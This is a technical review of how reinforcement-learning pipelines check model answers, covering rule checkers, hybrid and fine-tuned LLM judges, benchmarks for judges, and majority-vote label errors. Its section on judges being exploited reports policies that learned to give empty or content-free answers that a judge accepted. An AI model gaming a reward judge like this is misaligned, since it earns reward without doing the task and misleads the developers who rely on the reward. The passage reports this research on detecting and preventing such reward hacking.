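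Combining rules with a model judge can work even when the judge is weak. On DeepscaleR, the smallest DeepSeek model had a recall of only 77% when it judged every answer by itself, because it also failed on simple comparisons. The rules alone reached 93.5% recall, and the hybrid reached 96.8%. Precision dropped slightly, from 99.5% to 98.6%.

The trade-off was worse on Skywork-OR1, where recall rose from 87.7% to 90.3% but precision fell from 98.8% to 95.4%. Only about half of the additional answers that this judge accepted were correct.

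### What the hybrid adds in training

Huang and colleagues then tested whether the extra recall produces a better model. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on DeepscaleR with GRPO, using eight rollouts per problem. One run used rewards from Hugging Face's checker, and another used rewards from the hybrid with the smallest DeepSeek model as judge. They measured accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Before training | Rules only | Hybrid |
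|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 88.2 | 92.8 | 93.3 |
| MATH 500 | 64.6 | 80.0 | 82.4 |
| Minerva Math | 25.7 | 37.5 | 41.2 |
| OlympiadBench | 30.1 | 42.2 | 42.5 |
| AIME 2024 | 0.3 | 15.3 | 20.4 |
| AMC 2023 | 36.9 | 62.3 | 64.1 |
| Average | 41.0 | 55.0 | 57.3 |

The hybrid gained 2.3 points on average and took 25.7% more training time. The gap did not close with longer training. These are the best checkpoints of single runs, so some of the difference could be luck, but the hybrid also scored higher on other data with general-verifier as the judge. After training on Skywork-OR1, the hybrid averaged 60.6, compared with 58.7 for rules alone. After training on WebInstruct-Verified, where the rules missed more than half of the correct answers, accuracy on the science benchmark GPQA-Diamond was 45.0% with the hybrid and 41.4% with the rules.

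Xu and colleagues built a judge that also rechecks answers the rules reject but uses less compute. They made this model, TinyV, by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 159,000 examples, half with correct answers and half with incorrect ones. TinyV reads the question, the reference and the rejected answer, and outputs True or False. Using it added only 6% to the compute needed for training. A version that wrote out an analysis first produced similar results, but a training run with it took 54 hours instead of 19.

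Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy over four benchmarks was 54.5% with TinyV, compared with 51.8% with Prime Verifier alone. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved from 57.2% to 60.0%. Most of the gain came from HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 problems chosen because their answers are hard for rules to check, where Qwen2.5-7B rose from 58.6% to 68.7%. Over the other three benchmarks, the average gain was 0.2 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 1.6 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

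The choice of problems also favoured TinyV, because the training set consisted of questions on which Prime Verifier had produced false negatives. But the researchers scored the three standard benchmarks with Prime Verifier, which would give a small advantage to a model that had learned to write answers in the forms this checker recognises. This may hide some of TinyV's benefit.

Their measurements during training suggest how false negatives slow a model's learning. Early in a run with Prime Verifier, half of the problems had no accepted rollout, but only 35% had no correct rollout, according to language-model annotators. So for some problems, the checker gave every rollout a reward of zero even though at least one was correct, which provides no training signal in GRPO. By the end of training, about half of the problems had produced at least one false negative.

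Developers could avoid the difficulty by training only on problems with simple answers. Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 5,000 such questions from DeepscaleR, and it scored 53.0% on HardVerify-Math. It scored 58.6% when trained on hard-to-check problems with the same checker, despite the checker's false negatives. The two question sets also differ in difficulty and topic, so the form of the answers may not explain the gap, but the result gives some reason not to discard every problem that the rules handle badly.

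### When training exploits the judge

Since fine-tuning seemed to produce better judges, Huang and colleagues trained their own. They had the smallest DeepSeek model assess answers to 1,000 DeepscaleR problems, kept the outputs whose verdict matched GPT-4o's, and fine-tuned the model on about 20,000 of them to produce R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B. On the answers that the rules had rejected, fine-tuning raised the model's average precision from 68% to 73% and its recall from 49% to 62%. They then used the fine-tuned model in the hybrid in place of the original.

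To detect reward hacking, they had GPT-4o score the policy's new solutions to 1,000 training problems at each checkpoint. For about 450 training steps, GPT-4o's score stayed close to the hybrid's reward. After that, the hybrid's reward rose suddenly, GPT-4o's score fell steeply towards the end of the run, and benchmark accuracy collapsed.

The policy had begun to produce final answers with no mathematical content, and the judge wrongly accepted them as equivalent to the reference. Even the run's best checkpoint averaged only 55.6, compared with 55.0 for the rules and 57.3 for the hybrid that used the same model before fine-tuning.

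The same judge failed on two other datasets. On Skywork-OR1, the best checkpoint scored 55.5, about three points below the run that used only rules. On WebInstruct-Verified, GPT-4o's score and the reward diverged after about 200 steps, and the gap reached roughly 0.2. The best GPQA-Diamond result from that run was 35.9%, slightly below the untrained model's 36.4%.

The static test could not have predicted this, because its 8,000 responses were ordinary attempts at the problems, written by models that had never received a reward from the judge. If a policy in training even occasionally gives an answer that exploits a flaw in the judge, the rewards reinforce such answers, and they can soon make up most of its responses. OpenMathReasoning's fixed filter did not have this problem, because the models that wrote its solutions received no feedback from the judge.

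Fine-tuning alone does not explain the failure either, because General-verifier is also a fine-tuned judge and showed no sign of reward hacking on Skywork-OR1. To look for differences between judges, Huang and colleagues gave each one 13 types of deliberately empty or manipulative answers to 471 problems. The table shows each judge's average acceptance rate for these answers.

| Judge | Accepted |
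|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B | 18.8% |
| The same model before fine-tuning | 12.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct | 12.0% |
| general-verifier | 7.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 2.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 1.2% |
| xVerify-3B-Ia | 0.4% |

A high acceptance rate for manipulative answers in this test is a warning, but it doesn't show whether a particular training run will fail. The small DeepSeek model accepted 12.3% of these answers before fine-tuning, yet the run that used it as the judge reached 57.3. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policy was too weak to find the judge's flaws, so a stronger policy might find them.

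xVerify-3B-Ia, the most resistant judge in this table, is what the paper calls a discriminative verifier. It outputs a verdict directly, while the generative judges write an explanation first. Huang and colleagues think this helps because a misleading response has no explanation to influence.

They then trained Qwen2.5-7B with xVerify-3B-Ia as the judge in the hybrid. Over 550 steps, the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's score. Accuracy on AIME 2024 reached 21.7% at the last checkpoint, compared with 20.4% for the earlier hybrid. The researchers therefore recommend rules where they have high precision and recall, and a hybrid with a discriminative judge elsewhere.

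The last recommendation rests on one training run, which continued for about 100 steps past the point where the other judge had failed. GPT-4o is also an equivalence judge, so its score would not reveal a flaw it shared with xVerify. TinyV adds some support, since it also returns a verdict without an explanation and improved the models that Xu and colleagues trained with it.

### Stronger judges and harder tests

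The judges in these training runs had at most 3 billion parameters, because a judge has to assess many rollouts at every step. A larger model can be much more accurate. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to grade answers to IMO-AnswerBench, a set of 400 olympiad problems. The grader extracts the final answer from a solution and compares it with the reference. For example, it has to treat $(-\infty,-4)\cup(-4,\infty)$ and "all real numbers except −4" as the same answer.

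| Human verdict | Grader accepts | Grader rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 517 | 8 |
| Incorrect | 1 | 274 |

The grader agreed with human experts on 791 of 800 solutions, or 98.9%. The paper reports 98.9% as the accuracy on correct answers, but the grader accepted 517 of the 525 correct answers, or 98.5%. Its precision was 99.8%. Experts had selected the problems and reworded some so that each had a clear short answer, which made grading easier. The grader accepted one of the 275 wrong answers, and a single false positive is too few to estimate how often it makes that mistake.

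Two benchmarks test judges on a wider range of answers, and both are called VerifyBench. The one by Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) has 1,000 questions in mathematics, logic and general reasoning, collected from 41 sources, each with one correct and one incorrect response. The questions are split equally among those with numerical, algebraic, multiple-choice and short-text answers. At least two people labelled every response.

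The researchers also made a harder version, VerifyBench-Hard. They had five strong language models judge a large pool of responses and kept cases in which the models split three to two. People then labelled these cases too. Of the 1,000 responses in the final set, 709 are wrong, an imbalance that Yan and colleagues attribute to a tendency of larger models to accept incorrect answers. A judge that rejected every response would therefore score 70.9%.

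| Judge or checker | VerifyBench | VerifyBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Rejecting everything | 50.0% | 70.9% |
| Hugging Face's checker | 67.0% | 76.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 92.4% | 62.4% |
| GPT-4o | 93.2% | 72.6% |
| xVerify-3B-Ia | 90.4% | 82.7% |
| CompassVerifier-32B | 92.6% | 87.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.9% | 87.9% |

On the hard set, GPT-4o, whose judgments were the standard in Huang and colleagues' audit, does barely better than rejecting every answer would. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scores even lower, but it was one of the five models used to select the cases. When five judges split three to two, at most three are right, so they can average no more than about 60%. The hard set is useful for comparing judges that had no part in the selection, but it gives little indication of how often any judge errs on ordinary answers.

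The result for Hugging Face's checker on the standard set also puts the earlier audit in perspective. If the checker accepts no wrong answers, it gets all the incorrect responses right, and its recall $R$ follows from its accuracy:

$$\text{accuracy}=\tfrac12+\tfrac12R.$$

An accuracy of 67% then implies a recall of 34%, compared with about 93% in the audit. By type of answer, recall would be 71% for numbers, 51% for expressions, 10% for multiple-choice questions and 3% for text. The high figures in the audit therefore apply to mathematical answers in a format the checker expects.

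The other *VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) used 3,989 university-level and competition questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. QwQ-32B wrote one long solution to each, and people marked 45% of these as correct. In one test, the judge read the whole solution and could write at most eight tokens, so it had almost no room to reason.

Under these conditions, the specialised judge xVerify-9B-C, a larger relative of the one that held up in training, had an accuracy of 91.0% and a recall of 84.8%. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had a lower accuracy, 83.5%, but a higher recall, 93.7%. Since 45% of the solutions were correct, these figures imply that precision was about 95% for xVerify and 76% for Qwen, and that Qwen accepted about a quarter of the wrong answers.

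Results varied widely between subjects. xVerify-9B-C recognised 94% of correct answers in chemistry but only 54% in mathematics. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which NVIDIA chose as the judge for OpenMathReasoning, had 81% accuracy and 76% recall on the mathematics questions. It probably did better as NVIDIA's judge, because there it compared only final answers and could give a short explanation before its verdict.

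Li and colleagues paired every question with an expert-reviewed reference answer. Developers who label by majority vote have no reviewed answers to rely on, and *Checking the Checkers* (2026) notes that both rule-based and model-based checkers depend on a trusted key. Even curated keys contain mistakes. The two language models that reviewed rejected answers for Xu and colleagues found three problems whose reference answers were wrong. In tests that treat the key as correct, a judge that detects such a mistake and rejects a matching answer scores lower than one that only compares the answer with the key.

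## Why equivalence judges accept wrong answers and overrule references

An equivalence judge only has to decide whether a solution's answer matches the reference, even if the reference is wrong. But the judge is a language model, and it may instead base its verdict on facts and methods it learned in training. Tests with a trusted answer key rarely expose the difference, because the key usually agrees with what the judge learned. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave judges wrong reference answers to create disagreements.

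### Judges that do not follow the reference

The researchers took about 3,450 factual questions from four datasets. NQ-Open consists of questions people typed into Google, PopQA covers people, places and works, SciQ covers school science, and FreshQA includes questions about facts that change over time. They replaced each reference answer in two ways. A random replacement came from another question in the same dataset and was of the same type, such as a person or a number. A plausible replacement was a wrong answer written by GPT-5. They kept only replacements that all thirteen judge models marked wrong.

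GPT-4o then wrote one sentence that gave the original answer and another that gave the replacement. Each judge compared each sentence with each reference. A judge should accept the sentence that agrees with the supplied reference and reject the other, so random guessing would score 50%. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy seven of the judges lost when the reference was wrong.

| Judge | NQ-Open, random | NQ-Open, plausible | SciQ, random | SciQ, plausible |
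|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.7 | 1.2 | 42.3 | 15.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 30.4 | 3.2 | 49.3 | 16.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 24.2 | 5.3 | 57.6 | 15.7 |
| GPT-4o | 37.3 | 13.0 | 48.7 | 22.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | 28.9 | 5.8 | 49.3 | 19.1 |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 7.2 | 2.1 | 13.8 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5 | 2.8 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 1.3 |

On SciQ with random replacements, GPT-4o fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, and Qwen2.5-72B scored 35.1%, well below guessing. Larger Qwen2.5 models did no better than the smallest. The reasoning version of Qwen3-30B lost much less than the ordinary version, but reasoning helped the smaller 4-billion-parameter model less, and it still lost 40 points on SciQ.

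Lee and colleagues conclude that the weakness persists as models grow. That holds for the Qwen and Llama judges, but GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any dataset. A strong judge can therefore follow a reference that contradicts what it learned.

The average losses combine two kinds of error. These are the acceptance rates on SciQ with plausible replacements. A perfect judge would score 100%, 0%, 100% and 0%.

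| Judge | Right reference, right answer | Right reference, wrong answer | Wrong reference, same wrong answer | Wrong reference, right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 99.9% | 17.9% | 82.6% | 33.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 30.6% | 97.3% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o | 99.1% | 1.0% | 60.5% | 6.3% |
| GPT-5 | 99.9% | 1.1% | 99.8% | 3.6% |

When the reference was wrong, GPT-4o mostly failed by rejecting answers that matched it. Qwen2.5-72B accepted nearly all of those answers, but it also accepted most of the right answers, which contradicted the reference. When the reference was right, Qwen2.5-72B also accepted 30.6% of the plausible wrong answers.

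### Evidence that the judge's knowledge is responsible

Three further comparisons link these errors to what the judges learned in training. Accuracy fell further when the wrong reference named a famous person than when it named an obscure one. It also fell further on facts that never change than on fast-changing ones, which a model probably knows less well. Lee and colleagues also selected questions that a judge had answered wrongly and used its wrong answer as the reference. The judge was then about as accurate as with the original reference.

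This last result also shows that a judge does not ignore a reference just because it contradicts the judge's own answer. The original reference did so on these questions, yet the judge followed it about equally well. A model may be less confident in its wrong answers, or may recognise the right answer once it sees it.

The researchers tried several prompts to make GPT-4o follow the reference. Telling it to rely only on the reference reduced the loss on SciQ from 48.7 to 34.1 points for random replacements, but only from 22.0 to 20.2 for plausible ones. Worked examples hardly helped. Asking it to reason before giving a verdict reduced the loss for plausible replacements to 17.8 points, and a majority vote over several such verdicts reduced it to 11.8. But reasoning raised the loss for random replacements to 66.2 points.

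Lee and colleagues read 50 explanations from random-replacement cases in which reasoning had turned a right verdict into a wrong one. In all 50, the judge had explicitly set the reference aside. One question asked for Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, and the reference was the actor Bing Russell. The submitted answer matched the reference, but the judge wrote that the reference was incorrect, that the correct answer was Shere Khan, and that the submitted answer was therefore wrong.

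### What this means for a wrong voted label

Lee and colleagues did not test mathematics or voted labels, so the consequences for voting are inferred from their results. Their results with plausible replacements are the better guide, because a vote would hardly ever choose an unrelated answer. When a voted label is wrong but plausible, the outcome depends on whether the judge can tell that it is wrong.

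If it can, its failure to follow instructions may improve the data. The table applies the SciQ acceptance rates to the earlier example of 32 solutions, of which 18 are correct and 14 share the same wrong answer.

| Judge | Right label: wrong share of what is kept | Wrong label: correct solutions kept | Wrong label: wrong solutions kept | Wrong label: wrong share of what is kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
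| Qwen2.5-32B | 12% | 6.0 | 11.6 | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 1.1 | 8.5 | 88% |
| GPT-5 | 1% | 0.6 | 14.0 | 96% |

GPT-5 is the most accurate equivalence judge of the three, but it produces the worst data when the label is wrong. Qwen2.5-32B, the model NVIDIA chose for OpenMathReasoning, keeps a third of the correct solutions that contradict the label, but it also keeps more wrong solutions when the label is right. These rates come from science questions, and nobody knows how well they apply to mathematics.

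The order of checks also affects which labelling errors the judge can correct. In the hybrid that Huang and colleagues tested, the judge checks only answers that the rules reject, so it cannot reject an answer that plainly matches a wrong label. It can still accept a correct solution that contradicts the label.

A judge that makes the same mistake as the solver has no basis for overruling the wrong label. The comparison in which judges received their own wrong answers as references came close to this case, and the judges followed those references as reliably as usual. Such judges would accept solutions with the shared mistake and reject correct ones. How often the judge and solver make the same mistake therefore limits how many wrong labels the judge can correct.

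Majority votes also tend to be wrong on hard problems, where a judge is least likely to have the right answer. A judge can use its own knowledge to overrule a reference about a well-known fact, but it usually can't work out an olympiad answer if it writes only a short explanation. Any corrections would probably be mostly on easier problems, where most labels are already right.

### Showing the judge the question

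A judge that sees only the two answers has little chance to solve the problem itself, but it may need the question to settle units, rounding or context, so most judging prompts include it. Including the question makes the judge less reliable, and *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu et al., 2025) measured this effect with responses that contain no answer.

They had noticed the problem in a failed training run, in which Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct rewarded the policy for very short responses that contained no solution. To measure it, they gave judges ten such responses to the questions in five datasets, along with the correct reference answers, so every acceptance is a false positive. The table gives the average false positive rates for two Qwen2.5 models with and without the question.

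| Dataset | 72B, with question | 72B, without | 7B, with question | 7B, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-subject RLVR (varied subjects) | 51.4% | 4.9% | 9.0% | 0.2% |
| NaturalReasoning (open questions) | 62.3% | 50.1% | 15.2% | 2.3% |
| GSM8K | 87.6% | 0.0% | 12.8% | 0.7% |
| MATH | 78.7% | 2.8% | 22.1% | 6.1% |
| AIME 1983–2024 | 54.0% | 0.0% | 3.9% | 0.0% |

For mathematics, removing the question almost solved the problem with the larger judge. With nothing else to assess, a judge that sees the question may base its verdict on the question and the reference, which form a correct pair. This would not explain why Qwen2.5-72B still accepted half of the empty responses on NaturalReasoning without seeing the question.

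Zhao and colleagues recommend leaving out the question in mathematics, but warn that judges often need it for general reasoning. Their comparison counts only false positives on empty responses. A developer would also need to know how many correct answers the judge rejects when it can't use the question to check units or context.

The prompt may also explain why two studies appear to disagree about Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. Huang and colleagues found that it accepted only 1.2% of empty or manipulative answers, while Zhao and colleagues found an average of 66.8% when the prompt included the question. In their main test, Huang and colleagues gave general-purpose judges only the two answers. If they used the same prompt for the manipulative answers, the two results are compatible.

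Even on ordinary answers, the same judge can score very differently in two studies. On VerifyBench-Hard, Zhao and colleagues measured an accuracy of 84.3% for GPT-4o and 78.3% for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, while Yan and colleagues had reported 72.6% and 62.4%. Different prompts are a likely cause, so a judge's accuracy in one study is weak evidence of how accurate it will be with another prompt.

### Training a judge to reject empty responses

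A judge's size predicted how often it accepted empty responses no better than it had predicted whether it would follow a reference. Among the Qwen2.5 models, the smallest accepted the fewest empty responses, but its verdicts on ordinary responses barely agreed with GPT-4o's. The models with 7 and 14 billion parameters accepted few and agreed well with GPT-4o, but those with 32 and 72 billion accepted more. The proprietary models did better on average, but GPT-4o still accepted 14.6% of empty responses, Claude Sonnet 4 12.4% and OpenAI's o1 6.0%.

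Letting the judge reason and vote over five verdicts reduced the 72-billion-parameter model's average from 66.8% to 50.9%, but raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average from 12.6% to 40.4%.

Retraining worked much better. Zhao and colleagues added 20,000 negative examples to an existing set of 160,000 judged responses. To make the negative examples, they had GPT-4o-mini write solutions, kept only the first sentence of each and labelled it incorrect. That sentence usually restates the task without solving anything. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on all 180,000 examples.

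| Judge | Average acceptance of empty responses | Highest rate | Agreement with people (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| Fine-tuned on the 160,000 judged responses | 1.1% | 11.5% | 0.91 |
| Fine-tuned on all 180,000 | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 |

Ordinary judging examples produced most of the improvement. The added negatives removed most of the remaining errors without making the judge noticeably stricter elsewhere. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct had labelled the original 160,000 responses, but the smaller model trained on those labels did not pick up its weakness on responses without an answer, presumably because the set contained few of them.

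The test responses were not in the training data, but they were similar to it. A policy in training can search for other weaknesses in the judge, as it did in the runs by Huang and colleagues. The added examples also don't teach a judge to follow a reference that contradicts its knowledge. Lee and colleagues suggest fine-tuning on cases where the correct verdict requires this, but they did not try it.

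### Showing the judge the reasoning

Some judges read the whole solution instead of only its final answer. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, tested how the extra text affects judges that have no reference. They gave each judge a question and an answer, with or without the reasoning behind it, and asked whether the judge was certain that the answer was correct.

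The researchers report wrongly accepted answers as a share of all answers. Dividing that figure by the share of answers that were wrong gives the share of wrong answers that were accepted, shown below. The results are for 500 questions from Natural Questions, the source of NQ-Open.

| Judge | Wrong answers by Qwen3-8B: without → with reasoning | Wrong answers by DeepSeek-V3.1: without → with reasoning |
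|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% → 86% | 23% → 91% |
| GPT-4o | 30% → 29% | 17% → 87% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% → 23% | 18% → 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% → 8% | 12% → 63% |

Qwen3-8B became far more likely to accept a wrong answer when it saw the reasoning. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Claude used the weaker model's reasoning to find mistakes, although Claude also rejected 44% of the correct answers, up from 9%. When DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the reasoning, every judge accepted many more wrong answers. Tu and colleagues suggest that its explanations are well structured and plausible even when the answer is wrong.

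The weaker judge, Qwen3-8B, showed a similar pattern in mathematics. Of the 70 wrong answers to MATH problems in a balanced set, it accepted 37 without the reasoning and 59 with it. GPT-4o accepted one without the reasoning and six with it.

Irrelevant text also affected the judges. When the researchers inserted four true but unrelated sentences, such as one giving the length of the Earth's orbit, at the start of the reasoning, GPT-4o's overall acceptance rate fell from 48.6% to 18.4%. The same sentences at the end reduced it only to 39.2%. A judge could therefore reject a solution with the right answer because its reasoning is clumsy.

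An equivalence judge has a reference to check the answer against, so these rates do not apply to equivalence judging. This experiment does not show whether persuasive reasoning can also make a judge overlook a mismatch with the reference. Extracting the final answer before judging, as in the OpenMathReasoning pipeline, avoids that risk.

### The solver as its own judge

Some researchers use the same model to write solutions and to compare their final answers. Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, a study of weighted voting with five reasoning models, and call it "a known limitation". Their prompt gives the model two answers without the question, so it has little chance to solve the problem again, but it could still repeat its own misunderstandings of notation. They also rescored the results with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from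 another developer.

Tu and colleagues tested whether a model favours its own answers, again without a reference. Qwen3-8B answered 36.6% of the questions correctly, but immediately afterwards judged 61.4% of its answers to be correct. When it judged the answers and reasoning separately, it accepted 61.7%. Knowing that the answers were its own made almost no difference, and the model was too willing to accept them in both cases.

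When a label is chosen by majority vote among a model's own answers, using the same model as the judge adds no new knowledge. If a systematic error made a wrong answer win the vote, the model is likely to make the same error as a judge. It may still compare notation accurately, but it is less likely than a different model to reject a wrong label.

### Newer judges and uses in 2026

A strong judge that receives the question and a trusted reference can be accurate even on very hard problems. *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging* (2026) tested such a judge, a DeepSeek model, on questions from *Humanity's Last Exam*. The model could label an answer correct, wrong or uncertain, and one of the researchers reviewed 127 of its verdicts. Three answers were too ambiguous to assess. The researcher agreed with the judge on 120 of the other 124, or 96.8%, which is compatible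 with a true agreement rate of roughly 92% to 99%. The judge was also right on 195 of 200 constructed comparisons, half of them with equivalent answers.

Comparing two answers is easier than solving the problem, so hard questions need not hurt the judge much. But the references came from the benchmark, so high agreement with them doesn't show how the judge would treat a wrong label chosen by majority vote.

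Developers can also use a judge before they have a reference. In the procedure described in *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), a model compares pairs of answers and a program groups the equivalent ones. An answer becomes the label only if its group has at least five of eight votes. The judge has no reference to overrule at this stage, but it can cause a label error by treating different answers as equivalent, as a rule-based checker can.

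## Repeated sampling from one model: which voting errors more samples remove

A majority vote can choose a wrong answer even if every comparison between answers is accurate. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates two causes. The first, population-majority bias, occurs when the model's most probable answer is wrong. The second, finite-rollout variation, occurs when an answer other than the model's most probable one gets the most votes by chance.

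More samples reduce the variation, because vote shares settle towards the model's actual probabilities. They leave the bias in place.

### Two possible answers

Take a problem with two possible answers and an odd number $m$ of solutions, so that the vote can't tie. Each solution is correct with probability $p$, independently of the others. Three quantities describe the vote:

- $B$ is 1 if the model's most probable answer is wrong ($p<1/2$) and 0 if it is right ($p>1/2$).
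- $V$ is the probability that the winner of the vote differs from the most probable answer.
- $U$ is the probability that the voted label is wrong.

When $B=0$, the label is wrong exactly when the winner differs from the most probable answer, so $U=V$. When $B=1$, the label is right exactly when the winner differs, so $U=1-V$. One formula covers both cases:

$$U=(1-B)V+B(1-V)=B+(1-2B)V.$$

An upper limit on $V$ comes from Hoeffding's inequality. If $m$ independent results each lie between 0 and 1, their average falls short of its expected value by $t$ or more with probability at most $e^{-2mt^2}$, and the same limit applies to an excess of $t$. Here the expected share of correct solutions is $p$. For the winner to differ from the most probable answer, the observed share must land on the other side of one half, which is at least $|p-1/2|$ away. Therefore

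$$V\le e^{-2m(p-1/2)^2}.$$

The bound shrinks exponentially as $m$ grows, but slowly if $p$ is close to one half. Guaranteeing that $V$ is below 5% takes 150 samples when $p$ is 0.6 and about 15,000 when $p$ is 0.51.

With 33 samples and $p=0.6$, the label is wrong if at most 16 solutions are correct:

$$U=\sum_{k=0}^{16}\binom{33}{k}\,0.6^k\,0.4^{33-k}\approx 12.11\%.$$

The bound gives 51.7%, much larger than the actual error. If $p$ is 0.4 instead, $V$ is again 12.11% by symmetry, but $B=1$ and the label is wrong 87.89% of the time.

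| Samples | Label wrong, $p=0.6$ | Label wrong, $p=0.4$ | Bound on $V$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0% | 60.0% | 98.0% |
| 9 | 26.7% | 73.3% | 83.5% |
| 33 | 12.1% | 87.9% | 51.7% |
| 65 | 5.1% | 94.9% | 27.3% |
| 101 | 2.1% | 97.9% | 13.3% |

Votes in OpenMathReasoning often used few samples, so chance could have caused many label errors on problems that the solver gets right only slightly more often than wrong. More samples would have removed these errors.

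The table is an instance of Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about groups that vote between two options. The proof in *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) adds two votes at a time. Two extra votes can change the result only if the current winner leads by a single vote and both new votes go against it. With $q=1-p$, the probability of a correct label changes by

$$\binom{m}{\frac{m+1}{2}}(pq)^{\frac{m+1}{2}}(p-q).$$

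Only the last factor can be negative, so each additional pair of votes helps when $p$ is above one half and hurts when it is below.

The theorem assumes independent voters. Solutions from one model meet this assumption once the model and the problem are fixed, because each solution is a separate random draw. The model's misconceptions don't make the draws dependent, because they are already part of $p$.

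Over a whole dataset, let $\alpha$ be the share of problems whose most probable answer is wrong. As $m$ grows, the share of wrong labels approaches $\alpha$ instead of zero. On a mixture of easy and hard problems, label accuracy can rise and then fall, although *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists steady improvement with more samples as a property of majority voting. Suppose the model solves half of the problems with probability 0.85 and the other half with probability 0.4. Label accuracy rises from 62.5% with one sample to 64.6% with three, because the easy problems improve quickly. It then drops to 62.2% with 11 samples and 56.1% with 33, and approaches 50% as $m$ grows further. *Are More LLM Calls All You Need?* (2024) reports such a rise and fall for a mixture with these two success rates.

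### Many possible answers

With more than two possible answers, what matters is the gap $\Delta$ between the probability of the correct answer and that of the most common wrong one. *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (2025) gives a sufficient number of samples for the vote to be right with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$m\ge\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{\Delta^2}\qquad\text{if }\Delta>0.$$

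If $\Delta$ is negative, taking more samples makes a wrong label more likely. In each of the invented cases below, the model gives the correct answer with a probability of 30%.

| Wrong answers | Gap $\Delta$ | Samples sufficient for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Seven with 10% each | +0.20 | 150 |
| One with 28%, the rest rare | +0.02 | about 15,000 |
| One with 40%, the rest rare | −0.10 | No number is enough |

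A single sample would give the right label 30% of the time in all three cases. With unlimited samples, the vote would give the right label 100% of the time in the first two cases and never in the third.

The formula for $U$ also changes slightly. When the most probable answer is wrong, another wrong answer may win the vote by chance, so $U$ is at least $1-V$. When the most probable answer is right, $U$ still equals $V$.

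How widely wrong answers spread depends partly on whether the model reasons at length. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared two Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off, which changes the output without changing the weights. Each wrote eight solutions per problem. Althoubi measured the probability that two wrong solutions to the same problem share an answer:

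$$C=\sum_a\frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)},$$

where $n$ is the number of wrong solutions and $n_a$ the number that give the wrong answer $a$. Reasoning raised this probability in all ten comparisons across five benchmarks. For the 8-billion-parameter model on MATH problems, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51, while the number of distinct answers fell from 522 to 339.

Reasoning also made the models right more often. The average share of problems on which fewer than half of the solutions were correct fell from 36.9% to 13.6%. Voting on a reasoning model's solutions, as in OpenMathReasoning, therefore picks a wrong answer on fewer problems, but a correct answer that only a minority of solutions reach is less likely to win on the problems that remain difficult.

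Researchers can estimate $\alpha$ when they have an answer key. Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada (2025), in *Best-of-∞*, used at least 80 solutions per problem to estimate the accuracy of a vote with unlimited samples. On AIME 2025, the estimate was 90.0% for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and 73.0% for NVIDIA's Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2, so 10% and 27% of their labels would be wrong however many solutions a developer drew.

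Their sampling procedure reduces the number of samples needed to approach that limit. It draws solutions until the counts give strong enough evidence that the leading answer is the most probable one, so it stops early when one answer leads clearly, whether or not that answer is correct, and draws more samples when the vote is close. On MATH problems, it matched the accuracy of a fixed ten samples with an average of three, and that of a fixed hundred with about ten.

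Strong models' answers to easier tests may vary so little between samples that voting can correct almost nothing. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), voting over five samples per question corrected only 18 of GPT-5's first answers to 1,037 questions from the American law-school admission test. On the questions the models missed, they typically gave the same wrong option all five times.

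### Three observations from training

Wang and colleagues study test-time reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on unlabelled problems using labels from its own votes and is then tested on the same problems. The policy changes during training, and $p$, $B$ and $V$ change with it, so the decomposition describes one update at a time.

Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct generated 32 solutions for each of 83 problems from the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC). On some problems nearly all solutions agreed, while on others the votes were scattered over many answers. Another 32 samples could easily produce a different label for the problems with scattered votes.

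They then trained the same model on the AMC problems with 16, 32 or 64 rollouts per problem. With more rollouts, the accuracy of the voted labels fluctuated less from step to step, and the model's accuracy on the problems improved more steadily. This fits the prediction that more samples reduce variation, but it doesn't isolate $V$, because each run also produces a different policy.

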